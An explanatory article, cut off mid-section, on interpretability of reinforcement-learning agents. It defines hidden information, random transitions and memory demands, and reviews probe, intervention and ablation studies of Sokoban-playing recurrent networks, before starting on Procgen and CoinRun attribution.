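# Partial observability, random transitions and memory demands in agent interpretability

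## What are hidden information, chance and memory demands in an agent's environment?

Agent interpretability is the study of how neural networks that take actions choose them. Most of the work concerns reinforcement learning, a training method in which a network, called the agent, attempts a task many times while an algorithm adjusts its weights to increase the reward it collects. The task and everything in it make up the agent's environment. Explaining an agent means saying, in terms another person can check, what its internal activations represent and how they lead to its actions.

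The most complete explanations so far concern agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes the game as "fully-observable, deterministic". The whole board is visible, and a given move always has the same result. The player also doesn't need to remember anything, because the current board contains all that matters. Few tasks outside puzzles are like this. A delivery robot cannot see round corners, its wheels slip, and it may need a door code that it read ten minutes ago. It is unknown how much of the success in Sokoban comes from the methods and how much from the game. Asking that question properly requires definitions of the three conditions that Sokoban lacks (hidden information, chance and memory demands), which are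 easy to confuse with one another and with several related conditions.

### The formal model

The usual model of a fully visible task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R):

- S is the set of environment states, an environment state being everything about the game that determines what can happen next.
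- A is the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for that action in that state.

Most authors add a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which multiplies a reward once for every step the agent waits for it. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and the goal of training is a policy with a high expected sum of discounted rewards.

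An MDP can involve any amount of chance, including none. Its transitions are deterministic if T assigns probability 1 to a single next state for every state and action, and random if the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. In both cases, the agent knows the current state exactly, even if it can't be sure of the next one.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent lacks that knowledge. A POMDP adds a set of observations Ω and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of receiving observation o after action a has led to state s′. The agent receives o but never s′ itself. A task is partially observable when the current observation does not determine the environment state. The simplest case is occlusion, where some squares of a board are hidden. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability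 in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, point out that a single frame of an Atari video game is also partially observable, whereas researchers usually treat four consecutive frames as the full state. A single frame can show where a ball is but not which way it is moving.

An agent could still map each observation directly to an action. It would then do the same thing in every place that looks the same, which, as Kaelbling and colleagues note, tends to trap it in loops. To do better, it has to use its earlier observations and actions.

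### Belief states

The belief state is the ideal summary of that past. It assigns to each environment state s a probability b(s), given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Kaelbling and colleagues call it a sufficient statistic: once the agent has the correct belief state, no further detail of its history would tell it anything more about the present state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

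b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

*Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2025) splits this update into a prediction and a correction. The sum over s predicts the environment's new state before the agent takes the observation into account. The factor O then reweights each possible state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

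Suppose a target is in one of four rooms, each equally likely, and does not move. When the agent looks into the right room, it detects the target with probability 0.8. It never detects a target in an empty room. The agent looks into room A and finds nothing.

| Room | Belief before | Probability of finding nothing if the target is there | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |
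| B, C and D (each) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |

The four products add up to 0.8, and dividing each by 0.8 gives the last column. Room A is now unlikely but still possible, and the other rooms have become more likely, although the agent learned nothing about them directly. If a look into B also fails, the probabilities become about 0.083 each for A and B and about 0.417 each for C and D.

The prediction step changed nothing here because the target never moved. Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example in which it matters. Four squares lie in a row, the third from the west is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent starts on one of those three with equal probability. Moves east or west succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way. After the agent moves east twice without seeing the goal, its belief that it is in the easternmost square has risen to 0.736.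 With perfectly reliable moves, it would be certain, because two moves east from either of the other starting squares would have taken it through or onto the goal. So random transitions make an agent slower to work out hidden facts, even when its sensors stay the same.

### Random moves, random levels and random choices

A game can produce a different episode every time without having random transitions. Sokoban agents train on large collections of generated levels, so the starting state varies between episodes, but each push within a level has only one possible result.

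Random transitions penalise an agent for replaying a memorised action sequence, which random levels need not do. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrates the effect of random transitions on Atari games. It tests the Brute, an algorithm that exploits determinism by building a tree of the action sequences it has tried and replaying the best one. Random starting positions leave the dynamics deterministic, and methods like the Brute still do well under them. The paper then introduces sticky actions, where at each time step the environment repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of executing the agent's new one. On the game Asterix, this reduced the Brute's average score from 6,909 to 308. The score of DQN, a standard learning agent that responds to the screen, fell from 3,501 to 3,123.

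Sticky actions can also add a little hidden information along with chance. What happens next depends on the action the environment last executed, so that action is part of the environment state by the definition above, and it is hidden from an agent that cannot tell which action it was. This is an inference from the definitions, and it matters to anyone who wants to add chance alone.

Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that even a fully observed MDP behaves like a POMDP when an agent learns from a limited number of training conditions and must then cope with new ones. The agent's uncertainty about conditions it never met in training acts as a hidden part of the state. An agent trained on generated levels may therefore face hidden information in this wider sense even when the board is visible, presumably more so when there are few training levels.

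The agent is another source of variation. Many policies output probabilities and sample an action from them, so two runs on the same level can diverge even when the game has no randomness. Noise in the environment can have the same effect. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025), a benchmark that adds several types of randomness to Atari games, describes an unreliable action channel C(ã | a), the probability that the environment executes ã when the agent chose a. The effective transition probability is the sum of C(ã | a) × P(s′ | s, ã) over all ã, where P is the original transition function. A policy that occasionally takes a random action yields the same statistics as a channel that corrupts actions at the same rate. However, the experimenter can turn off the policy's sampling at test time, by always taking the most probable action, without changing the game, whereas removing the channel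 does change it.

### Memory and delayed reward

Memory demand is how much past information an agent must keep, and for how many steps, in order to act well. It often arrives together with delayed reward, and the two are easy to take for one. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, separate them with formal definitions. Write h₁:ₜ for the whole record of observations and actions up to step t. The reward memory length is the smallest n for which the last n observations, with the actions between them, predict the expected reward as well as the whole record does:

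E[rₜ | h₁:ₜ, aₜ] = E[rₜ | hₜ₋ₙ₊₁:ₜ, aₜ], for every step, history and action

A transition memory length does the same for the next observation. Ni and colleagues prove that the optimal policy that needs the least memory requires no more history than the larger of these two lengths. In an MDP both lengths are at most 1, which is the formal version of the remark that a Sokoban player doesn't need to remember anything.

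Delayed reward is a matter of credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action led to a later reward. The credit assignment length is roughly the number of steps before the total reward after the best action exceeds the total after any worse one. An MDP that gives reward only at its final step T has a credit assignment length of T and a memory length of at most 1. Such a task may be very hard to learn, but a trained agent doesn't need to remember anything to perform it.

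Two small mazes show the separation in the other direction. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent sees at the first step which of two goals gives a reward, walks down a long corridor and has to turn the right way at the end. It is penalized immediately whenever it fails to advance, so the credit assignment length is 1, while the memory length is the whole episode. The Active T-Maze moves the clue one square behind the starting point. The agent must first step away from the goals, and the benefit of that move appears only at the end, so both lengths equal the length of the episode. Agents built on transformers, networks that can use a long window of past inputs, solved the passive maze at memory lengths up to 1,500. Agents built on LSTMs, an older recurrent design, began to fail at 250. On the active maze, both kinds failed once the length reached 250. If researchers had tested only the active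 maze, they could easily have attributed the transformers' failure to poor memory.

Reward memory length does not measure how many bits an agent must remember, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge, though this matters for interpretability. The passive maze requires the agent to remember one bit for 1,500 steps. A task that required remembering a detailed floor plan for 20 steps would have a far shorter reward memory length, but it would probably occupy much more of a network. Reward memory length can also overstate how long the network itself must hold information. For a task called Repeat First, Ni and colleagues estimate that the reward memory length is the whole episode but that an optimal policy needs to look back only two steps, presumably because the agent can copy the answer from its own last action.

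Hidden information need not create a memory demand. Tao and colleagues show this with three versions of Battleship, a game of firing at ships on a concealed grid. In the first, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit, so it must remember where it has already fired. The second displays every past hit and miss, so the agent has nothing to remember, though the ships are still hidden. The third also shows the ships. Switching directly from the first version to the third therefore removes both the memory demand and the hidden information.

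### How hidden information and chance trade places

MineSweeper resembles the middle version of Battleship. The mines lie in fixed positions, and the numbered tiles stay visible, each giving the count of mines next to it. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He et al., 2026), which presents a set of small games in fully and partially observable versions, uses MineSweeper to illustrate that transitions can be deterministic at one level of description and random at another. Given the positions of the mines, a click on a given tile has only one possible result. Given only the numbered tiles, the result can be random, because two layouts can match every number on the board while the same click is safe in one and fatal in the other, and the player cannot tell which layout she is in.

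The exchange also works in the opposite direction for any game. Ng and Jordan (2013) prove in *PEGASUS* that every MDP or POMDP has an equivalent POMDP with deterministic transitions. They draw all the random numbers in advance and store them in the state, hidden from the agent. A state s becomes (s, p₁, p₂, …), where each p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each action uses up the next number. For example, if a move leads to one place with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3, the environment goes to the first place when p₁ is at most 1/3 and to the second otherwise. Corresponding policies earn the same expected reward in both forms.

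The distinction is still meaningful. The numbers on MineSweeper's board are evidence about the mines, and a player who reasons from them will lose less often, whereas nothing that happens before a p is used is evidence about its value. To explain what an agent learns, it is therefore useful to ask whether past observations could improve its prediction. If they could, training can favor building something like a belief state; otherwise, the agent can at best account for the probabilities of different outcomes.

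Barsainyan and colleagues give a formula that splits the two. For an observation o and action a, with b the probability of each underlying state given o:

Var[s′ | o, a] = E_b[Var(s′ | s, a)] + Var_b[E(s′ | s, a)]

The first term is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the true state, and the second is the uncertainty that arises because different states look alike. In MineSweeper the first term is zero, but the four rooms example has both kinds. After the failed look into A, a look into B will detect the target with probability 0.3125 × 0.8 = 0.25, and the variance of that yes-or-no result is 0.1875. Of this, 0.05 comes from the unreliable look and 0.1375 from not knowing where the target is. Better information about the target's room could remove the larger part but not the smaller.

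### Storage and workspace

A recurrent network's recurrent state is the set of activations it carries from one step to the next. Their obvious use is to store facts that the agent can no longer see. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, show that a simple mechanism can do this. Their linear recurrent filter exactly reproduces the logits of the belief state (its probabilities before the final normalising step) when transitions are deterministic.

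The four-room example makes the result plausible. Each room starts with a score of 0, and each look that fails to find the target adds ln 0.2, about −1.61, to that room's score. After one look into A, exponentiating and normalising the scores gives A a probability of 0.2 ÷ 3.2 = 0.0625, as before. The task requires storing only a running total for each room. If the target wandered at random, each step would mix the rooms' probabilities before the next look, and simple addition would no longer be exact. Zhao and colleagues have a second filter for nearly deterministic transitions, whose error in identifying the state becomes vanishingly small. Both filters are constructions, so they show what a network could do but not whether training finds the same solution.

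The other use of memory is as workspace for a computation too long to finish in one step, even if the game hides nothing. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that a Sokoban agent keeps a partly built plan in its recurrent state, and that it solves far fewer levels if that part of the state is wiped at every step. So a network's dependence on its recurrent state does not show that its task demands memory. Wang and colleagues add that a memory component may help on a fully visible task merely because it brings more parameters.

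In principle, wiping an agent's internal state once and then waiting should show whether the agent was using it for storage or as workspace. The agent can rebuild lost workspace from the board, given time, but it can't recover a stored fact that is no longer visible until it goes back to look. This is an inference from the definitions, and the two uses may well share the same activations in an agent that must plan around things it cannot see.

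### Probes and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network by identifying what its internal parts represent and how they compute its output. One common tool in the work on agents is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen concept from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues use linear probes, which give each possible answer k a score wₖ · g, where g is the vector of activations and wₖ is a vector of learned weights, and report the answer with the highest score. An accurate probe may be computing the concept itself from simpler information in the activations, so they also train probes on the bare observation and check whether the probes trained on activations are clearly more accurate. Even then, a probe shows only that the information is present in the activations.

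An intervention changes activations or weights to test whether they cause behaviour. Suppose a probe outputs "room B" for an agent searching the four rooms, and the experimenter shifts the agent's activations along the probe's weights until the probe outputs "room C". If the agent then heads for C, those activations influence its choice. If it still heads for B, the probe has detected something correlated with the agent's destination that does not affect it.

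## How completely has an agent been explained in Sokoban, where all is visible and nothing is random?

Researchers have studied trained agents with probes and interventions more thoroughly in Sokoban than in any other game. They can trace, down to individual weights, how one small network builds routes for a box, drops those that hit a wall and turns the remaining route into a move. They still cannot label about a fifth of the network's channels or predict when the agent will switch from one box to another. The explanation is detailed enough to show which parts of the mechanism depend on the board being fully visible and on moves having predictable results.

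### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the agent moves around a walled grid with four boxes and four targets. It can step up, down, left or right, and stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The agent cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, earns 10 for finishing the level, and gets a small penalty for every step. Most researchers use levels from Boxoban, a public collection with 900,000 training levels on an 8 × 8 playing area and separate sets of medium and hard levels.

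The best-understood agents belong to the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) family, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. They are model-free, meaning they are not given the rules of the game or a planning algorithm. An LSTM layer has a memory and gates, which are learned multipliers that control what the layer writes to the memory and reads from it. A ConvLSTM arranges the memory as a grid and updates each square from the 3 × 3 patch around it, using the same weights for every square. DRC(3,3) stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. A new observation therefore passes through nine layers of computation before the agent acts.

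Each layer has 32 channels, and a channel holds one number for each square of the board. The three layers together amount to 96 sheets of numbers laid over the board, each aligned with it apart from a fixed offset of a square or two. Every layer carries two sets of these sheets, c and h, from tick to tick:

c ← f ⊙ c + i ⊙ j

h ← o ⊙ tanh(c)

Here ⊙ multiplies square by square. The network computes the gates i, j, f and o from the observation, the previous value of h and the output of the neighbouring layer. Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much h and c matter by replacing each with its average value at the start of every move. Replacing c reduced performance by about 21%, while replacing h left the network unable to solve any levels, so they focused their explanation on h.

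Two other parts work on the whole board at once. One feeds a pooled summary of each layer into the next tick, so distant squares can affect each other quickly. The other is a fully connected layer that takes input from all the squares after the last tick and outputs the action and an estimate of future reward.

The published results come from two separately trained DRC(3,3) networks. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels from the easiest set. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained and released the other, which has 1.29 million parameters, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). It solves 99.3% of the easiest levels, 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones. Most of the same team analysed this network in the 2025 paper on path channels.

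### Reading a plan from the recurrent state

A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought to look for. Sokoban's rules are local, since what happens to a square depends on its neighbours, and Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would also plan square by square. They defined two concepts:

- Agent Approach Direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, or "never" if it won't.
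- Box Push Direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square, or "never".

Both concern the future, so the experimenters know the correct answers only once the episode is over.

The linear probes were trained on 3,000 episodes. A 1 × 1 probe reads the 32 activations at a single square of one layer and has only 160 weights, so it can do little of the work of computing a route itself. These probes did far better than equivalent probes that read the raw board. Widening the window to 3 × 3 squares improved the raw-board probes considerably but barely improved the activation probes, which suggests that the network had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

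Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as an ordered list of actions. They trained probes that read an entire layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the 1 × 1 probes but only modestly outperformed the raw-board baseline. The agent's plan is therefore more like a set of directions attached to squares of the board than an ordered list of actions.

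To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, the same team built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The team added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

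| Layer of the intervention | Agent takes the long path | Box takes the long route | Same edits with random vectors (agent, box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% | 33.7%, 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% | 29.8%, 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% | 27.8%, 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size sometimes worked, and some worked far more often than others, so the gap between the trained and random vectors is more informative than the raw success rate. The levels were also built by hand to have two clear alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar interventions on ordinary hard levels in 2024 and needed a more precise edit. They made the smallest change to the activations that raised the probe's score for the chosen direction above a threshold, and set the scores for the other directions to zero.

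On average, this redirected a box 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if they counted a success when any of the three alternative directions worked without immediately trapping the box. For the agent's own steps, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%, far below the 90% or more in the hand-built levels. In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the agent's planned steps influence its next action only when it is not pushing a box. In ordinary play, the plan for the boxes seems to determine what the agent does.

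### Plans that improve with time

The agent's plan is still incomplete when its first move is due. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, giving it 15 extra ticks with an unchanged board. Over those ticks, the probes predicted the agent's eventual actions with steadily increasing accuracy. In another set of levels, a tempting first push blocks the corridor to a second box. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. A process that extends a route by a limited distance at each tick would behave this way.

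Once formed, the plan extends many moves ahead. In the network from the 2024 paper, the box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Six extra steps at the start raised the share of medium levels solved from 76.6% to 81.3%, mostly by preventing early pushes that would have made the level unsolvable.

The network also gains extra time on its own. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Most of the 13,702 cycles they collected on medium levels began within the first five steps. The plan was worse at the start of a cycle than at comparable moments elsewhere, with a probe score (F1, where 100% is perfect) of 51% compared with 68%. It then improved faster, by 0.96 percentage points a step compared with 0.60.

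Two interventions support the idea that the agent walks in circles to gain computation. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The team also retrained the network with an extra "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agent waited instead of walking, while the total time it spent in cycles stayed about the same. Some cycles may still be accidental, since the improvement during cycles overlaps with the improvement outside them.

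### How the network builds a route

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network constructs it. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected each of the 96 channels of h and found that many could be read without a probe.

| Group | Channels | What activity at a square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box from here in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will step from here in the channel's direction |
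| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some single-direction channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over.

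The network starts building a route from both ends. Weights that read the observation detect boxes, targets and the agent, and activate a few neighbouring squares in the path channels. These activations mark the first pushes away from a box and the last pushes towards a target.

The network then lengthens these fragments with what the paper calls plan extension kernels, small grids of weights that copy activity from one square to the next. Suppose R(x, y) is the activity of a box-right channel, with x increasing to the right. In simplified form, the forward kernel adds w × R(x, y) to R(x + 1, y), because a box pushed right from x lands on x + 1, where the agent can push it right again. The backward kernel adds the same amount to R(x − 1, y), because a box pushed right from x may have arrived from x − 1. A turn kernel adds v × R(x, y) to the box-down channel at (x + 1, y). Because v is smaller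 than w, routes run straight until something stops them. The kernels contain part of the rules of Sokoban, although the network was never trained to predict the next board.

On their own, the kernels would extend a route through walls and past targets. The observation and the entity channels prevent this by adding negative activity at walls, at targets and next to boxes.

The same negative activity lets the network abandon a route that leads to a dead end. In one 20 × 20 test level, a route grew backwards from a target to a junction, continued straight on, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. Strong negative activity appeared there, and the extension kernels carried it back towards the junction. The route weakened until an alternative branch took over and connected with the fragment growing from the box. When the experimenters forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network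 drew a route straight through the wall. They repeated this intervention on cases from 512 levels, and it prevented the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative activity also has other functions.

Two complete routes may compete for the same box. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, so the most active direction suppresses the rest, a process known as winner-takes-all. In a level built with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active after the weights between the two competing channels were set to zero. Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so a push planned for later isn't suppressed in the meantime.

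The network prefers short routes mainly because they connect first. To show this, the team started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The longer route won when each lacked two squares, but lost when it lacked three and the shorter one still lacked two. The channels carry no running total of the step penalty.

To turn the surviving box route into a move, weights copy it into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. One set of next-action channels picks out the direction at the agent's square, and another spreads it over the whole board, where the output layer uses it. After the move, the new observation shows the agent and perhaps a box in new positions. The weights that detect them have the opposite sign to the plan, so they erase the part the agent has just carried out.

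Researchers have disagreed about whether this process is search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value, because they had found neither simultaneous plans nor a separate value for each. Bush and colleagues, who studied how the probes' arrows developed, thought the process strongly resembled a search from both ends at once. The 2025 results mostly favour Bush and colleagues' view, as competing routes coexist and the network chooses between them. A route's strength acts as a rough score, but it does not estimate the reward the route would bring.

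### Gaps in the explanation

The best evidence that the path channels hold the plan comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a network to see what it contributes. At every step, Taufeeque and colleagues set the carried-over value of chosen channels to zero and let the network recompute those channels from the current observation. The channels lost what they had retained from earlier steps but could still take part in the current computation.

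| Channels that lose their carried-over values | Drop in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

With equal numbers of channels, the loss is about four times as large for path channels. The 10.5% loss for the other group is still too large to ignore. That group includes the 21 unlabelled channels, so the experiment can't establish that they are unimportant, although the paper's appendix describes them as "not very useful".

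The labelled channels contain unexplained activity too. Linear predictions of each channel, based on the board and the future moves of the agent and the boxes, had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activity for box-movement channels, or roughly 44% of its variance. The averages were 0.51 for agent-movement channels, 0.48 for combined ones and 0.40 for unlabelled ones. The paper treats these as lower bounds, because a simple linear prediction misses routes that the network considered and dropped. The extension kernels also look cleaner when averaged than they do individually. Many single kernels match the idealised pattern, but most are shifted or have an extra square or two.

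Some behaviour has no explanation. The agent may push one box part of the way, move another and then return to the first. This saves walking, but the known mechanism does not explain when the agent switches boxes. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can also change the chosen route for no apparent reason.

The main findings recurred in four more networks that the team trained from different random starting weights. The team labelled the channels in these networks automatically, by how well each channel predicted future moves. On the original network, this method agreed only moderately with the manual labels for the box and agent channels (an F1 score of 73.7%). It found 28 to 36 planning channels in each new network, against 38 in the original. The new networks also had similar extension kernels, and most of the networks had the clear winner-takes-all pattern.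 The team did not repeat the ablations or the backtracking experiment on the new networks, so those results come from only one network.

The explanation does pass a practical test. The original network fails on zig-zag levels of 16 × 16 squares or more because its activations for a route fade as the route gets longer. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2, without retraining, let the network solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 × 25. Larger multipliers sometimes made the activity chaotic.

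### What each step relies on

The mechanism is known in enough detail to ask which of its steps would fail in a different game. The entries below are inferences from the published mechanism.

| Step | Visible board | Certain moves | Fixed board frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start routes at boxes and targets | Needs both in view | Not needed | Needs activity to land on the matching square |
| Extend routes | Needed only to know where to stop | Assumes one landing square per push | Assumes that neighbouring squares stay neighbours |
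| Stop and backtrack | Needs walls in view | Not needed | Needs walls to line up with the stored route |
| Choose between routes | Not needed directly | Ignores the risk that a move goes wrong | Needs competing routes to meet on the same square |
| Erase completed moves | Needs the agent and boxes in view | Tolerates a move that fails, may not tolerate a wrong push | Needs new positions to line up with the old plan |
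| Output a move | Needs the agent in view | Not needed | Needs a board of fixed size |

Bush and colleagues tested how much the agent depends on walls staying fixed by changing levels partway through an episode. In their examples, when a new wall blocked the planned route, the agent planned another. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three of five examples and kept its old plan in the other two. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. The known mechanism offers a compatible explanation. A new wall creates negative activity that breaks up the existing route, but removing a wall only allows a new fragment to grow, and that fragment must compete with the established route. Keeping the old plan in such cases does no harm in ordinary Sokoban, because walls never disappear.

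The dependence on deterministic moves is harder to judge. Each extension kernel encodes a single result for a push, and the competition between routes ignores what might go wrong along the way. A route through a corridor where one slip would trap a box therefore ranks equally with one across open floor if both connect equally fast. However, the agent uses the board to decide what to erase from its plan. If a move simply failed, the board would stay the same and so, presumably, would the plan. That is what happened during the forced waiting steps, when the experimenters discarded the agent's chosen actions and its performance improved. A plan stored as arrows on a map also survives a slip better than a list of actions would, because an agent that lands on another planned square can continue from there. A slip that pushes a box the wrong way is more serious, as it can make the level unsolvable.

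Bush and colleagues' agent had already experienced some unplanned moves in training, because it sampled its actions from its own probabilities while learning and took the most probable action only afterwards. It could reduce that randomness by becoming more confident, but it could not have reduced randomness in the game itself.

Each square of the recurrent state has to refer to the same place on the board from one tick to the next, and Sokoban's fixed frame makes this possible. Many games instead centre the view on the player, so the whole scene shifts with every step. A DRC agent would then have to shift its stored route by one square after each step or rebuild it. The size of the board matters much less. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output layer, which accepts only 10 × 10 boards, with a small probe that reads the next action from the last ConvLSTM layer. The probe matched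 the original action 77.9% of the time on medium levels, and with it the network solved some levels several times larger in area than any it had trained on.

### Recurrence as extra computation

If the recurrent state serves mainly as workspace in Sokoban, a network without that state should also be able to plan. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with 24 blocks of convolutional layers on the same levels. It could carry nothing over from one move to the next.

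The ResNet also appeared to plan. Probes for the two concepts became more accurate with each block, up to about the 10th for box pushes and the 16th for the agent's own steps. The arrows on the map therefore developed from block to block much as they develop over ticks in a DRC agent. In one example, the early blocks assigned two boxes to the same target and later ones redirected one of them. Adding probe vectors to the activations changed the agent's route, most successfully in the first block, although the vectors had to be four times larger. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary, and in two of the four levels it illustrates, the ResNet had no successful plan by its 10th block. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that a ResNet of their own has a plan that affects its behaviour.

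What the ResNet lacks is the ability to continue working on the same plan after each move. This should matter most on difficult levels, and the solve rates in the 2025 paper fit that expectation:

| Network | Easiest levels | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 99.3% | 76.6% | 42.8% |
| ResNet | 97.9% | 59.4% | 26.2% |
| DRC(1,1) | 89.4% | 28.1% | 7.8% |

DRC(1,1) has a recurrent state but only one layer and one tick, and it does much worse than the ResNet on every set. A recurrent state is therefore of limited use in Sokoban without enough computation. The networks also differ in size and in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of recurrence.

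A shortage of computation probably also explains why wiping the path channels at every move does so much damage. The agent can rebuild its plan from the board, but it has only nine layers of computation to do this before the next wipe, which is presumably too few on a difficult level.

The board shows everything except how many steps have passed. Bush and colleagues ended each episode after a limit drawn at random between 115 and 120 steps, so by a strict definition the step count is a hidden part of the environment state. The researchers' informal notes on the other network describe one channel whose activity rises steadily through the episode and another that may track either time or expected reward. If those notes are right, the network keeps a little information in memory even in this game. Nobody seems to have tested whether this information affects the agent's choices.

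This work concerns one game and a few convolutional networks, apart from Bush and colleagues' preliminary probing of an agent in Mini PacMan. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer, or an agent trained on another game, might learn a very different algorithm. Bush and colleagues call for a better understanding of how a network's architecture and its environment's dynamics affect whether planning emerges.

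## What do the Procgen studies show, and what did they leave out?

Procgen offers a partial check on whether the Sokoban results depend on the game. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) designed this suite of 16 video games, described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, to test whether agents cope with levels they have never seen. The games build new levels by algorithm. Researchers have looked closely inside agents for two of them: CoinRun, where the screen scrolls and hides most of the level, and Maze, where everything is in view. Neither agent had a recurrent state, so the results provide some evidence about hidden information but almost none about memory.

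### What the games show and hide

In every Procgen game, the agent receives a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions. Cobbe and colleagues describe all transitions as deterministic, with a footnote about Chaser, a game modelled on Ms. Pac-Man. Its enemies make pseudorandom decisions that depend on the level's seed, a number the agent never sees. Ng and Jordan use a similar construction to turn a game of chance into a deterministic one with hidden random numbers. For an agent meeting a new level, the enemies may be as unpredictable as if they moved at random.

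Maze, Heist, Miner and Dodgeball seem to show the whole level by default, since Cobbe and colleagues restrict the view in these four games only in a special variant. They describe CaveFlyer and Jumper as partially observable by default. Even a frame that shows the whole level doesn't show speed, and the same is true of a single Atari frame. The original CoinRun showed the player's speed with two grey squares in a corner of the image. The Procgen version removed the squares, which made the game significantly harder.

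Other games still display facts that the player would otherwise have to remember or discover. Heist, in which the player collects keys to open coloured locks, shows the collected keys in a corner of the screen. Jumper has a compass that gives the direction and distance of the goal. These displays leave the agent with less to remember, although some information stays hidden, as in the version of Battleship that shows all past hits and misses.

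The standard Procgen agent acts on one frame at a time. When Cobbe and colleagues gave it the last four frames or added an LSTM, performance was broadly similar. The LSTM helped in Jumper, perhaps because finding a way through a large, partly hidden world takes some memory, but its training was unstable in Leaper and Ninja.

### An agent that sees one frame at a time

In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps to the right, past buzzsaws, enemies and chasms, to reach a coin at the end of the level. In 2020, researchers trained a convolutional network on the original version for about 2 billion steps and tried to find out which objects it responded to. They chose a network without a recurrent state so that they would never need to visualise several frames at once. This made the analysis much simpler but excluded any mechanism that carries information through time.

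Their main tool was attribution, which divides one of the network's outputs among the activations that produced it. They applied it mostly to the value output, which in this game estimates the chance of reaching the coin, with a small discount for delay. Let A be the activations of one layer and F the rest of the network, which turns A into the value. The shares are

A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

where ∇F is the sensitivity of the value to each activation. The integral averages that sensitivity as all the activations grow together from zero to their actual size, and the shares add up to F(A) − F(0). Suppose F simply multiplied two activations, 2 and 3. Each would receive a share of 3, and together they would account for the whole output of 6. Using only the sensitivity at the end point would give each a share of 6, or 12 in total.

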